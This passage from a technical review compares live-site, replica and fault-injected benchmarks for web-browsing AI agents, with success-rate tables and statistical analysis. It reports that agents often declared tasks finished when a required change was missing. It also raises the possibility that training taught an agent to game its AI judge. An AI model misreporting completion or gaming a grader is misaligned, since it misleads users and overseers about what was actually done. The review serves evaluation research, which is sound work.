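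*WebHarbor* reports that website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated by 2026. Fixed dates could account for about half of these. Testers can easily update the dates, but a discontinued feature is harder to replace.

### What a blocked run means

Bot detection is now the larger problem. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, it blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The WebHarbor team builds replicas, so it has an interest in showing that live tests go wrong, but the figure is striking because Xue and colleagues had already excluded sites with strong bot protection from the benchmark. Either more sites had added protection since 2025, or the team's setup triggered it more often.

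A site that blocks an agent during a test may also block it in real use. If a shop turns away every automated browser, an agent can't buy anything there for a user, however capable it is. But a block can also result from the tester's network. Hundreds of visits from one data centre, each in a new browser with no history, look suspicious, while one visit from a customer's home may not. The agent's typing and clicking can also contribute. To tell these causes apart, a tester can have a person try the same task on the same machine, then run the agent from another network.

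How a tester scores blocked runs can change the result more than a new model does. If a share $b$ of runs is blocked and the agent succeeds on a share $s$ of the others, excluding the blocked runs gives a score of $s$, while counting them as failures gives $(1-b)s$. *WebHarbor* reports 70.4% for its own small agent on Online-Mind2Web, excluding invalid runs. If bot detection had stopped 38% of that agent's runs, counting them as failures would give about 44%.

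The first number is closer to the agent's skill, though only on sites that don't block it, and the second is closer to what a user on the same network would get. Testers should therefore report $b$ and $s$ separately. Excluding blocked runs also leaves fewer tasks for comparing several agents. In one analysis for *WebHarbor*, only 139 of the 300 tasks had valid runs for all three agents.

### Why live tests avoid logins and purchases

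Of those 139 tasks, 128 only asked the agent to find information. WebVoyager leaves out sites that require a login, and He and colleagues say that using only tasks without a login complies with the sites' terms of service. Akkil and colleagues changed "book a hotel" to "find a hotel", which made the task clearer but also confirmed that the agent would not be asked to book anything.

The reasons against testing on live sites are mostly practical. A tester can't reset a live shop, purchases cost money, and posts and messages reach real people. An agent that makes a mistake can also harm outside systems, and even a harmless agent may get its account suspended.

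These omissions matter most for safety. A tester can learn from a lookup that an agent misreads prices, but not whether it would pay the wrong seller, send a private document to a stranger or delete an account without asking. These mistakes are hard to undo, and an agent with a high score on a live benchmark may never have had the chance to make one.

### How live testers answer these costs

One way to handle changes in live sites is to keep refreshing the tasks. Pan and colleagues record each task's solution, replay its clicks on the live site at intervals, and get a report when a step no longer works. They repaired 18 tasks in three months, each with about half the human work of the original annotation. Assuming they monitored all 542 tasks in their dataset, they repaired tasks at a rate of about 13% a year, which is close to their expiry rate and quite manageable.

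Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but old and new scores then come from different tests. Akkil and colleagues suggest formally removing dead tasks and recalculating earlier scores without them. Scores then stay comparable as long as testers publish each task's result, but the benchmark shrinks with each removal.

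For tasks that require a login, testers can open their own accounts and have the agent send messages only between them. They can also let the agent go through checkout and block the final request, as Zhang and colleagues do in ClawBench. These methods make many more tasks possible, but test accounts fill up with old carts and searches, and some sites forbid automated use. Sites may also treat a new account with no purchase history as more suspicious than a real customer's.

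Repeated runs help account for random variation. Pan and colleagues ran each of six models three times on their 104 test tasks. GPT-4, the best of these 2024 models, completed 23.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while Mixtral-8x22B completed 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A single run could easily have ranked Mixtral several places higher or lower. It also helps to run all the agents on the same day and from the same network, so that any change to a site affects them equally.

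However, repeating tests can't identify which change to a site caused an agent to fail. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out that live sites expose agents to real change, but it is unpredictable and nobody can study it under controlled conditions. If an agent's score drops by five points between March and June, the tester can't restore the March version of the site and change one thing at a time.

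## Can edited content and timing stand in for a changing web?

A tester who controls a site can take a saved version of it, change one thing and run the agent again. The tester might raise a price, move the search box or make the server fail once. A mutation is a deliberate change like these to a test site's content, errors or timing.

*WAREX* argues that ordinary benchmarks give "a false sense of reliability" because their sites never fail, and that testers can correct this by adding faults to the sites they already have. The objection to such mutations is that they are more controlled than changes on the live web. A tester injects known faults, often one at a time, and normally makes sure that the task is still possible. On the live web, a redesign, a slow server and an expired login can occur together, and the task may no longer be possible.

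Much of this dispute comes from mixing up two quantities. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which a change of type $k$ lowers an agent's success rate when it occurs, and let $f_k$ be the share of live tasks in which it occurs. If such changes rarely coincide, the agent's expected loss on live sites is roughly

$$L \approx \sum_k f_k\,\Delta_k.$$

Mutations let a tester estimate $\Delta_k$ for each change the tester thinks of. They don't help estimate $f_k$, and the sum omits changes nobody thought of.

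### Where to make a change

A tester can make a change in five places:

| Place | What the tester can change | What the tester can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Products, prices, messages, dates, missing records | Delays, error codes, how a button behaves |
| Page template and scripts | Layout, labels, pop-ups, clicks that do nothing | Server errors, stored data |
| Recording | Anything in a saved response | How the missing server would have reacted |
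| Traffic in transit | Delays, error codes, the contents of a response | Data already on the server, clicks that send no request |
| Agent's observation | The text or image that the agent receives | The page itself |

Testers can best change content, such as a price, in the database, because the site's own code then shows the change on every page that uses it. But they need access to the database, so they can't do this on live sites. They have to introduce other faults outside the database. *PrimBench*, the documentation of a benchmark built from altered websites, points out that planted data can't slow a response down, and that a server can't detect whether the click behind a request landed on the right button.

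Editing the observation takes the least work, because the tester only has to alter a screenshot or an accessibility tree. But the page itself doesn't change, so a button added to a screenshot does nothing when the agent clicks it. According to *WAREX*, earlier tests of this kind stopped once they had recorded whether the agent clicked an inserted pop-up, so they couldn't measure how the pop-up affected the rest of the task.

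Testers can change traffic in transit on almost any site, including live sites and sites whose code is secret. To do this, they need an intercepting proxy, a program between the browser and the server that can read, change, delay or block traffic.

### Changing one price in a recording

A recording's responses are all in a file, but editing them is difficult because the same fact usually appears in several of them. Suppose a recorded shop sells a kettle for $39 and charges $5 for delivery, with free delivery above $50. The tester wants to know how an agent handles the task if the kettle costs $52.

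| Response | Recorded | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | $39 | $52 |
| Data that the page's script loads | 3900 (cents) | 5200 |
| Search results, cheapest first | $39, in second place | $52, in fifth place |
| Cart | $39 + $5 delivery = $44 | $52 + free delivery = $52 |

A search-and-replace for "$39" would miss the second row, where the price is in cents. Many pages contain the price once in their HTML and again in background data, which a script uses to redraw the page. If the tester edits only the HTML, the page may show $52 for a moment and then go back to $39. The tester also has to move the kettle down the search results, remove it from any list of kettles under $40, and work out the delivery charge that the shop's server would have calculated.

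Editing a page can also change the requests it sends. If the page's script sends the price when the agent clicks Add to Cart, the edited page sends 5200. The recording contains only a request with 3900, so the result is a cache miss unless the tester edits that request too. Saved responses are often compressed, so the tester may have to decompress them before editing and then correct the length stored in the file. Some pages also list a checksum for each script, which the tester must update after editing a script or the browser won't run it.

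The requirement behind all this is that one version of the shop could have sent every response. Write $g$ for the shop's server program, $s$ for its state and $q_i$ for the requests that read from it. The edited responses $r_i$ are consistent if there is a single state $s$ such that

$$r_i = g(q_i, s) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

One edit to the database is normally enough on a hosted application, because $g$ is running. A recording has no $g$, so the tester has to do by hand what $g$ would have done.

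If the tester forgets to update the search results, the agent sees the same kettle at $39 in the list and $52 on the product page. It may go back to look for the cheaper offer, or stop and ask the user. Both are sensible reactions to a contradiction, but the tester would probably record either one as a failure to handle a price rise.

Real shopping sites show conflicting information for short periods, for instance when the search index lags behind the database. A tester can reproduce this on purpose, but checkout should then show the current price, as it would on the real site.

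To simulate a price that rises during the task, a tester needs two edited versions of the recording and a rule for switching between them. For example, the replay could show a kettle at $39 until it is in the cart and at $52 afterward. A page that is already open should keep showing $39 until the browser requests it again.

A tester can check every response by hand in a short subtask like those of Srivastava and colleagues. A purchase with search, cart and checkout involves many more responses, so it's usually easier to edit the database of a hosted shop.

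### How WAREX injects a fault

*WAREX* leaves the site alone and alters its traffic, in five steps:

1. The tester starts mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy, and sets the agent's browser to send its traffic through it.
2. The tester makes the agent's machine trust the proxy's own certificate. Websites encrypt their traffic, so a program in the middle would otherwise see only scrambled data. With the certificate in place, the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the server, and can read everything that passes between them.
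3. A rule picks the requests to interfere with. It names an exact address or a pattern, and a frequency, such as the first time, every third time or a few random times per task.
4. When a request matches, a script applies the fault. It can delay the response, replace it with an error or add something to the page.
5. The proxy encrypts the altered response again and sends it to the browser. The agent picks its next action from what it now sees. The server's own content stays as it was.

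The method doesn't require the tester to change the code of the agent or the benchmark, but it fails with software that accepts only one particular certificate.

The experiments used three faults. For a network error, the proxy waited 10 seconds and then showed an error page. For a server error, it returned status 500, the code for a general server failure. For slow scripts, it delayed the page's JavaScript files by 10 seconds. In each case, a good agent should notice the problem and refresh the page, as most people would.

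The main results come from 2025 and from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they illustrate the method and don't describe current agents. The table gives success rates on 660 WebArena tasks, 112 REAL tasks and 643 WebVoyager tasks:

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, refresh prompt | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
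| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, refresh prompt | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up when it encountered network errors. Its average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2, and the cost per task fell by 71%. WebVoyager's average run grew from 17.1 to 24.4 steps. *WAREX* suggests that WebVoyager's agent declared tasks infeasible because it detected that the whole connection was down, but the longer runs look more like it kept trying without success.

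The preprint doesn't specify how often network and server errors occur in these runs, so the size of the drops is hard to interpret. An error that disappears after one refresh is a much milder test than an error on every second page.

### The refresh prompt

The team then added a few sentences to the agent's instructions, telling it to refresh the page after a temporary error. With server errors, the preprint's text reports gains of 4% on WebArena, 1.9% on REAL and 0.25% on WebVoyager. Its table shows similar gains on the first two, 3.7 and 1.8 percentage points, but an 11-point gain on WebVoyager, from 30% to 41%. The table is probably right, because the text elsewhere reports a 1.4-fold drop on WebVoyager with server errors, which matches a fall from 42% to 30%.

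With network errors, the prompt nearly restored the score on WebVoyager, raising it from 2% to 41%, and roughly doubled the score on WebArena. On REAL, the agent completed four tasks instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. It did follow the prompt's advice to keep going, taking 19 steps on average instead of 6.

These gains show that some agents could recover when the prompt named the errors and the remedy. They are weaker evidence that an agent would recover from a fault nobody had described to it. The prompt also told the agent not to use Google instead, which matters mainly for WebVoyager, whose software sends the agent to Google when a page fails.

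The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *WAREX* doesn't mention the prompt. It reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of recovery from injected faults improved its error recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. That could be, for example, a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

### What a delay measures

Slow scripts lowered agents' success on WebArena and REAL, but success on WebVoyager rose by 2%. *WAREX* attributes this to WebVoyager's live pages loading so many scripts that delaying five requests per task has little effect, while a sandbox page has only a few and may depend on each one.

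Another possible explanation is the browser driver, the library that passes the agent's actions to the browser and decides when a page is ready. The agents on WebArena and REAL used Playwright, and their performance fell noticeably once delays exceeded 5 seconds. WebVoyager's agent used Selenium, and its performance fell only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. The experiment's 10-second delay falls between these thresholds, so the live sites may have looked robust because Selenium waited for them. Running all three benchmarks with the same driver would separate the two explanations.

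Suppose the agent clicks at 0 seconds and a delayed script arrives at 10 seconds. If the driver takes its screenshot at 5 seconds, it captures a half-built page. If the model then takes 8 seconds to choose its next click, that click lands at 13 seconds, after the page has changed. If the driver waits until the page has finished loading, the agent gets a complete page and never encounters the fault. The same delay can therefore be a hard test for one agent but have no effect on another, even if both use the same model.

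The harness, the rest of the software around the model, has a similar effect. It may retry a failed page by itself or hide an error message from the model, and it determines what the model can notice. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, compared with 15 times for GPT-OSS, which reads only text and can't see that a picture is missing. Testers who report results with delays should therefore also report the driver, its waiting rule, and when it captured each observation.

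A fixed delay of 10 seconds is also more regular than real slowness. *PrimBench* lists alternatives such as delays that grow over the session, mostly short delays with a few very long ones, slow periods that affect neighbouring requests together, and delays that affect only saving.

### Keeping a change in timing consistent

Timing can produce contradictions just as prices can. When an agent clicks Place Order, the proxy can delay either the request or the response. If it delays the request, the shop hasn't received the order yet, so the order isn't in the agent's order history. If it delays the response, the order is already in the history while the checkout page still shows a loading symbol. Both happen on real sites, but an agent that clicks again is more clearly at fault in the second case, because it could have seen the order. In a replay, the tester has to edit the order history to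 match the case being tested.

Responses can also arrive in the wrong order. While an agent types "kettle", the page may request suggestions for "ke" and then for "kettle". A proxy can hold the first response until the second has passed. The page should ignore the late response, but a badly written one will replace the suggestions for "kettle" with those for "ke". Either outcome is realistic because the site's own script produces it. A tester can't reorder everything, though. If a script requests a product's reviews, they can't arrive before the script does, so an edited recording that put them on the page earlier would show an impossible sequence.

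Many scripts stop waiting for a response after a set time and show their own message, such as "Something went wrong, try again". If the limit is 8 seconds, a delay of 10 seconds triggers this message, and the agent sees what a customer would see. If a proxy replaces the response with a standard error page instead, the message doesn't appear. Timeout tests also need a running clock, so they won't work with a replay tool that stops the clock to avoid cache misses.

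### One set of tasks on six designs

Faults like these last seconds or minutes, but a redesign can make an agent's habits permanently useless. Ishmam and Marino test for this with TimeWarp, which has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each site has six versions, which they modelled on web designs from different eras with the help of archived snapshots. Each site's data stays the same across its versions, and so do the 231 goals, which makes 1,386 tasks across the six versions.

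The versions differ in layout and page elements as well as colours and fonts. Some of the older ones put the search box at the bottom of the page or leave out the table of contents in a long article. The version that represents today's web uses icons for search controls, and its pages may include pop-up advertisements. The older pages are harder to navigate visually but have simpler HTML, so they can be harder for an agent that reads screenshots and easier for one that reads text.

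Ishmam and Marino found that agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to version changes, and that agents working from text became brittle after training on a single version. To get training examples for every version, people refined a plan for each goal on one version, and a stronger agent then carried out the plan on all six. This produced 757 successful runs for 768 training tasks. Training on such runs raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7% and that of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. The variety of designs may explain these gains, but so may the stronger agent's reasoning, plans and notes, which the models also learned to imitate.

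TimeWarp largely avoids the contradictions of an edited recording, since each version is a complete front end that draws on working data. But each version changes the layout, code and workflow together, so if an agent does worse on the fifth version than on the fourth, the tester can't tell which changes are responsible. The versions also differ in familiarity, because training data probably contains many more pages in today's style, and a design from 1999 is unfamiliar to an agent in a different way from a design of 2027.

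### The same task with and without a fault

The largest paired test so far, BreakingWeb, covers faults and misleading content. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. It has 519 tasks and 519 altered versions on seven self-hosted sites, including copies of Gmail, Amazon and Booking. *PrimBench* seems to describe the same benchmark under an earlier name, with the same tasks but 530 altered versions.

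An agent attempts each task twice, once on the unmodified site and once with an intervention, with the same instruction, starting data and rule for success. Yin and colleagues accept an intervention only if it is the same on every run, leaves a trace that the agent can notice, allows a competent user to recover, tests mainly one ability (such as planning, patience or checking one's work), and matches a failure that occurs on real sites.

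In one example from *PrimBench*, the agent has to star an email. The server answers the first two attempts with status 503, the code for a service that is temporarily unavailable. An agent that keeps trying succeeds, but one that replies "Done" after the first click gets no credit because the evaluator checks the mailbox data and finds no star.

| | Unmodified | With intervention | Drop in points |
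|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 |

The people did a subset of 140 tasks. Their smaller drop is good evidence that most of the interventions leave the task possible.

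In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues could classify, these six agents declared themselves finished while a required change was missing. The most damaging common intervention was a false success, where the site displays a save confirmation without saving, and the agents failed 70% of those runs. The agents already had instructions to verify the task before finishing, so telling an agent to check its work seems to help less than telling it to refresh a broken page did on WebVoyager.

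Some interventions are less fair than the five conditions suggest. One task asks for the cheapest item in the Electronics category, which is a $7.99 cable. The intervention adds three similar products at the same price, but the evaluator still accepts only the original cable. An agent that chooses one of the new products fails, even though it has done what the user asked.

This intervention also makes the site ignore the first two attempts to add anything to the cart, so a failure could come from either change. About 40% of the interventions combine changes at two or three levels of the site. In a partial breakdown, decoys alone lowered pass rates by 4.8 points, silent failures alone by 51.5 and the two together by 57.1. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the three groups contain different tasks, but the gap between 4.8 and 51.5 is still large. The average drop of 22.9 points therefore depends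 heavily on how many interventions of each kind the catalogue contains.

The 22.9-point drop is not an estimate of the loss on the live web, which depends on how common each fault is there. Suppose silent failures affect one live task in 1,000. At 51.5 points each, they would lower an agent's overall pass rate by about 0.05 points. The interventions that test patience, mostly delays and temporary errors, lowered the six agents' pass rates by 10 points on average. If one live task in five involves a slow or unreliable page, the overall pass rate would fall by 2 points, or about 40 times as much. These frequencies are invented, but they show how a milder fault can lower the overall pass rate more if it is more common.

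### How to make the comparison

A tester who wants to know what a single change does to an agent should do the following:

1. Use the same task, starting state and limits in both runs, and leave enough steps for the agent to recover. Yin and colleagues allowed 40 actions, and fewer than 1% of runs reached that limit.
2. Send the unmodified run through the same proxy, with no fault switched on. *WAREX* did this and found no loss of accuracy, but the proxy made tasks take about 10% longer. Without this run, a tester could mistake the proxy's effect for the fault's.
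3. Make one change, and log whether it reached the agent. An agent that never opens the altered page hasn't taken the test.
4. Apply the same scoring rule to both runs, based on the site's stored data where possible, since an altered page can report a success that never happened.
5. Repeat both runs several times in alternation.
6. Have people try the altered task, to find out whether it is still possible and whether the scoring is fair.

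Pairing also makes the result more precise. Of $n$ tasks, let $b$ be the number that the agent completes only on the unmodified site and $c$ the number that it completes only on the altered one. The estimated drop and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The published percentages for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply that $b$ is about 156 and $c$ about 13, with $n = 519$. The drop is then 27.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.9.

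An intervention that makes a task harder shouldn't turn a failure into a success, so chance probably explains most of the 13 tasks that the agent solved only after the site was modified. Chance must also explain some of the 156 losses, since the agent would have failed a few of those tasks on a second unmodified run. The 41.7% failure rate on previously solved tasks therefore overstates the effect of the interventions, while the drop of 27.6 points doesn't have this problem. A tester can measure the effect of chance directly by running the agent twice on the unmodified site.

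Yin and colleagues repeated part of their test, running the same 140 tasks three times. The drop was 27.1 points for Opus 4.7 and 27.6 for Sonnet 4.6, varying between rounds by 1.4 and 2.5 points respectively. On all 519 tasks, the drops were smaller (22.9 and 22.2 points), so the choice of tasks affects the result at least as much as random variation between rounds.

Drops in percentage points can mislead when agents start from different pass rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell by 15.0 points when it used only screenshots, compared with 27.6 when it read the page as text. But the screenshot version started at 28.1% and lost more than half of that, while the text version lost 38% of its starting rate. Reporting both the point drop and the proportional drop avoids making a weak agent look robust.

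These comparisons measure $\Delta_k$. To estimate $f_k$, testers need logs of how often each fault occurs on live sites today, but the evidence in use is old. *WAREX* chose its three faults based on studies published between 2005 and 2011. Teams that test on live sites already record their runs, so they could calculate how often slow pages, server errors and redesigns occur and use those rates to weight the results of injected faults.

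## Do sandbox scores predict results on live sites?

People who rely on a sandbox usually assume at least one of three things about it. Here, $S(a)$ is agent $a$'s success rate in the sandbox and $L(a)$ is its success rate on live sites.

- Ranking: if $S(a) > S(b)$, then $L(a) > L(b)$.
- Level: $S(a) \approx L(a)$.
- Training transfer: if practice in the sandbox turns agent $a$ into agent $a'$, then $L(a') > L(a)$.

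A sandbox that gave every agent twice its live-site score would rank the agents correctly but overstate how well each one performs. Its scores could be used to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether either is good enough to use. Training transfer, which matters to people who build agents, is defined without $S$.

### Three models on 70 live tasks

Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, wrote 532 tedious tasks for four of WebArena's hosted sites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. They also wrote 70 chores for live websites and ran three models on both sets:

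| Model | Sandbox (532 tasks) | Live (70 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so we can learn little about current agents from their scores, but the comparison is still useful. The three models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in six.

Seventy tasks is a small sample. GPT-5 completed 22 of them, which gives a 95% interval of

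$$0.314 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.314 \times 0.686}{70}},$$

or roughly 21% to 42%. Gemini completed 17, with an interval of about 14% to 34%. GPT-4o completed four and is clearly last.

The live test confirms that GPT-4o is worse than the other two models, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 is better than Gemini. GPT-5 completed only five more tasks than Gemini. Even if it completed every task that Gemini did plus those five, which would be the strongest possible evidence for GPT-5, two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time.

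### Rankings with more agents

*WebHarbor* has a comparison with four agents, on the live sites of the WebVoyager benchmark and on replicas of the same sites:

| Agent | Live | Replicas | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

All six pairs of agents are in the same order on the replicas as on the live sites, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The margins are less stable. Qwen3-VL-235B leads GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the replicas, so a slightly different set of tasks could have reversed their order there.

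The two columns may not come from the same tasks or the same month. The live score for Qwen3-VL-4B is identical to one that another table in the paper credits to an earlier study, so it may be older than the replica scores.

Kar and colleagues tested six models on 500 tasks on invented sites and on three live benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web, DeepShop and WebTailBench. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 14 rank in the same order on the invented sites and on Online-Mind2Web. The exception is a trained model with 2 billion parameters and an untrained one with 4 billion. The untrained model scores 1.5 points higher on the invented sites but about a point lower on each live benchmark.

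The agreement is good, but this is an easy test. All six models are from the Qwen3-VL family, in three sizes, each with and without the same training. Bigger models and trained models tend to do better almost anywhere, so the result doesn't show that invented sites can rank agents from different developers.

### A ranking that reverses

Three agents that start from the same small model are a harder case. The model's developers first trained it to imitate recorded runs. They then trained one version on 704 live websites by reinforcement learning, in which the agent practices and is rewarded for success. The WebHarbor team trained another version the same way on 123 of its replicas.

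| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebHarbor test set (replicas) | WebArena (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Trained on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Trained on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Training on live sites raised the model's live scores by 14 and 20 points but lowered its scores in both sandboxes. The drop on WebArena could be chance, since it is only about 13 of 226 tasks. The drop on the replicas, about 29 of 306 tasks, is less likely to be chance. A developer who relied on those replicas would have rejected the agent that did much better on live sites.

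The two rankings may differ because the tasks differ, even if the replicas are faithful. Many of WebHarbor's tasks require logging in or changing saved data, while the live benchmarks mostly involve finding information. Training on live sites may have made the agent better at looking things up and worse at everything else. In that case, each ranking is correct for the kind of task it covers.

Rankings also depend on the harness. With a harness that works through screenshots and mouse clicks, GPT-4.1 passed 26.4% of the WebHarbor test tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 26.9%. With OpenCode, a coding agent that also had browser tools, GPT-4.1 passed 1.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 79.7%. Even if a sandbox ranks two models correctly in one harness, that ranking may not predict their order in another.

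Flawed checks make it hard to tell the strongest agents apart. Miyai and colleagues examined the 229 WebArena tasks that three models had all failed and found annotation or scoring errors in about 134 of them, or 20% of the tasks they had run. They estimate that scores on the original benchmark would level off at around 80%. Agents near such a ceiling get similar scores even if their performance on live sites differs widely.

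### Why the levels differ

GPT-5's live score in WebChoreArena is 16.9 points below its sandbox score, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 29 points. The gap is probably real, but it doesn't measure how closely the sandbox matches live sites, because the live tasks were different and may have been harder. The agents also had written tips for each sandbox site, such as where to find past orders, and would have been at a disadvantage on live sites if they had no equivalent tips there.

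Sandbox and live results may also differ because some live sites block agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove (2026)*, which tests how well online shops work for AI agents, points out that a failure on a live site doesn't show whether the agent was incapable of the task or the site prevented it. Miyai and colleagues report that many sites blocked their agents, but they don't report how many runs this affected.

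Blocking alone could roughly explain both gaps. Suppose the live sites differed from the sandbox only in blocking a share $b$ of runs, and blocked runs counted as failures. The live score $L$ would then be $(1-b)S$, where $S$ is the sandbox score. GPT-5's scores would require $b$ to be 35%, and Gemini's would require 34%. Both values are close to the 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks that bot detection blocked in WebHarbor's experiments. Harder tasks could also explain the gaps, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

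Students completed 50.2% of a sample of the sandbox chores but did not try the 70 live ones. A much lower human score on the live chores would have suggested that those tasks were harder, while a similar score would have suggested that sites were blocking agents or that the agents had difficulties people don't have.

In WebHarbor's comparison, all four agents scored higher on the replicas than on the live sites, by 4.4 to 18.8 points, so no fixed correction would convert a replica score into a live one. The team attributes the higher scores to less content drift and fewer access restrictions. But WebHarbor's main live results exclude runs spoiled by a CAPTCHA or similar obstacle. If this comparison excludes them too, access restrictions can't explain the gap, and a more likely reason is that the replicas are smaller and easier to search.

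Srivastava and colleagues found that agents scored lower on real pages than on generated ones, which also suggests that generated sites inflate scores. But the real pages were recordings, so the result doesn't show how scores on either kind compare with scores on live sites.

Sandbox scores can also be lower than live ones. The replica-trained agent in the table above scored 81.2% on WebVoyager's live sites and 30.0% on WebHarbor's test set. The difference in tasks changed its score by 51 points, far more than any score gap between a site and its copy in these studies. A sandbox success rate is a poor guide to live performance unless the live tasks are of the same kind.

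### Does practice in a sandbox help on live sites?

The evidence for training transfer is stronger. Kar and colleagues trained Weblica-8B from Qwen3-VL-8B, and it improved on both invented and live sites:

| Benchmark | Base model | Weblica-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sites | 56.9% | 70.6% | 13.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| DeepShop (live) | 24.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
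| WebTailBench (live) | 21.8% | 33.5% | 11.7 |

Each score is the average of three runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Not all of the gain came from training in sandboxes. Before the reinforcement learning, Weblica-8B was trained to imitate 51,700 successful runs by a larger model, apparently on live sites. Kar and colleagues report that reinforcement learning then added more than imitation had at every model size they tried, so probably more than half of the gain came from the sandboxes.

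A model trained on invented sites scored higher than one trained on recordings of real sites, both on Online-Mind2Web (39.2% against 35.3%) and on WebTailBench (33.5% against 30.2%). The model trained on recordings scored slightly higher on DeepShop (35.8% against 34.2%), but the difference is small enough to be noise. The scores for invented sites are identical to Weblica-8B's headline scores, so the published model seems to have been trained only on invented sites, although the description of the setup mentions both kinds.

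Invented sites can have working carts and logins, which recordings of real pages mostly lack. This may be why the invented sites prepared an agent better for the live web. They also had an advantage on Online-Mind2Web, because Kar and colleagues had designed them around the skills that its tasks require. That design doesn't explain their lead on WebTailBench as easily.

### Replicas against live sites as training grounds

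*WebHarbor* provides a more direct test by comparing two agents that differ mainly in where they trained. One trained on 2,102 tasks on live websites and the other on 2,288 tasks on replicas. Both had the same starting model, training method and type of reward. The replica-trained agent scored higher on both live benchmarks, by 7.1 points on WebVoyager and 3.4 on Online-Mind2Web. None of WebVoyager's 15 sites was among the replicas used to train it.

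If this result holds up, developers can train agents without sending thousands of unfinished bookings to real companies, and may get better agents too. But the experiment used only one model, with 4 billion parameters. The live scores for the other agents come from an earlier paper, and the websites may have become easier or harder since then.

GPT-4.1 judged whether runs succeeded both in training, where its verdict set the reward, and on WebVoyager, so an agent could raise its WebVoyager score by learning to write answers that GPT-4.1 accepts. This doesn't favour the replica-trained agent over the live-trained one, since both had the same reward, but it could inflate the gain over the starting model. That gain was 23 points on Online-Mind2Web, where o4-mini was the judge, so learning what GPT-4.1 accepts is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

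### Gains that stay inside the sandbox

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,856 runs from WebAnything's replicas. Its success rate rose from 24.2% to 34.1% on REAL and from 16.4% to 29.7% on WebArena Verified. Both benchmarks are sandboxes, so the gains show only that skills carry over from one set of sandboxed sites to another.

Only the third benchmark, a set of long tasks called Odysseys-Easy, could be evidence about live sites, and it has just 44 usable tasks. The number the model fully completed rose from two to four, and a score that gives partial credit rose by about 6 points.

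The gain on WebArena Verified was also uneven. Success on tasks that change data rose from 10.5% to 42.0%, but success on tasks that retrieve information fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. Many of the trained model's answers were in the wrong format. When Xie and colleagues ignored the format, its retrieval score was 32.3%, so formatting errors explain at least part of the fall.

Srivastava and colleagues similarly report in their abstract that practice on generated pages raised their model's success rate on recorded real pages from 48.8% to 52.8%, or about eight more tasks out of 200. This test was also run in a sandbox, not on live sites.

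### Why a training gain doesn't validate the scores

A sandbox can teach an agent useful skills without measuring its performance accurately. Better results on live sites therefore don't prove that the sandbox is realistic, though developers sometimes treat them as proof. Suppose every date picker on a practice site works like a real one, but checkout accepts any postcode. An agent that practises there will get better at choosing dates on live sites. Its score for completed purchases will still be too high, and it can't be used to tell whether the agent types postcodes correctly.

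In WebHarbor, scores on replicas understated how much training helped on live sites. Practice on replicas raised the starting model's score by 21 points on WebVoyager and 23 on Online-Mind2Web, which both use live sites. On WebHarbor's own test set, which uses replicas, programmed checks showed a rise from 29.1% to 30.0%, or about three tasks. A developer who had tested only on the replicas would have concluded that the training had hardly worked. When an AI judge scored the same test, the gain was larger, from 35.5% to 41.5%, but still much smaller than on the live sites.

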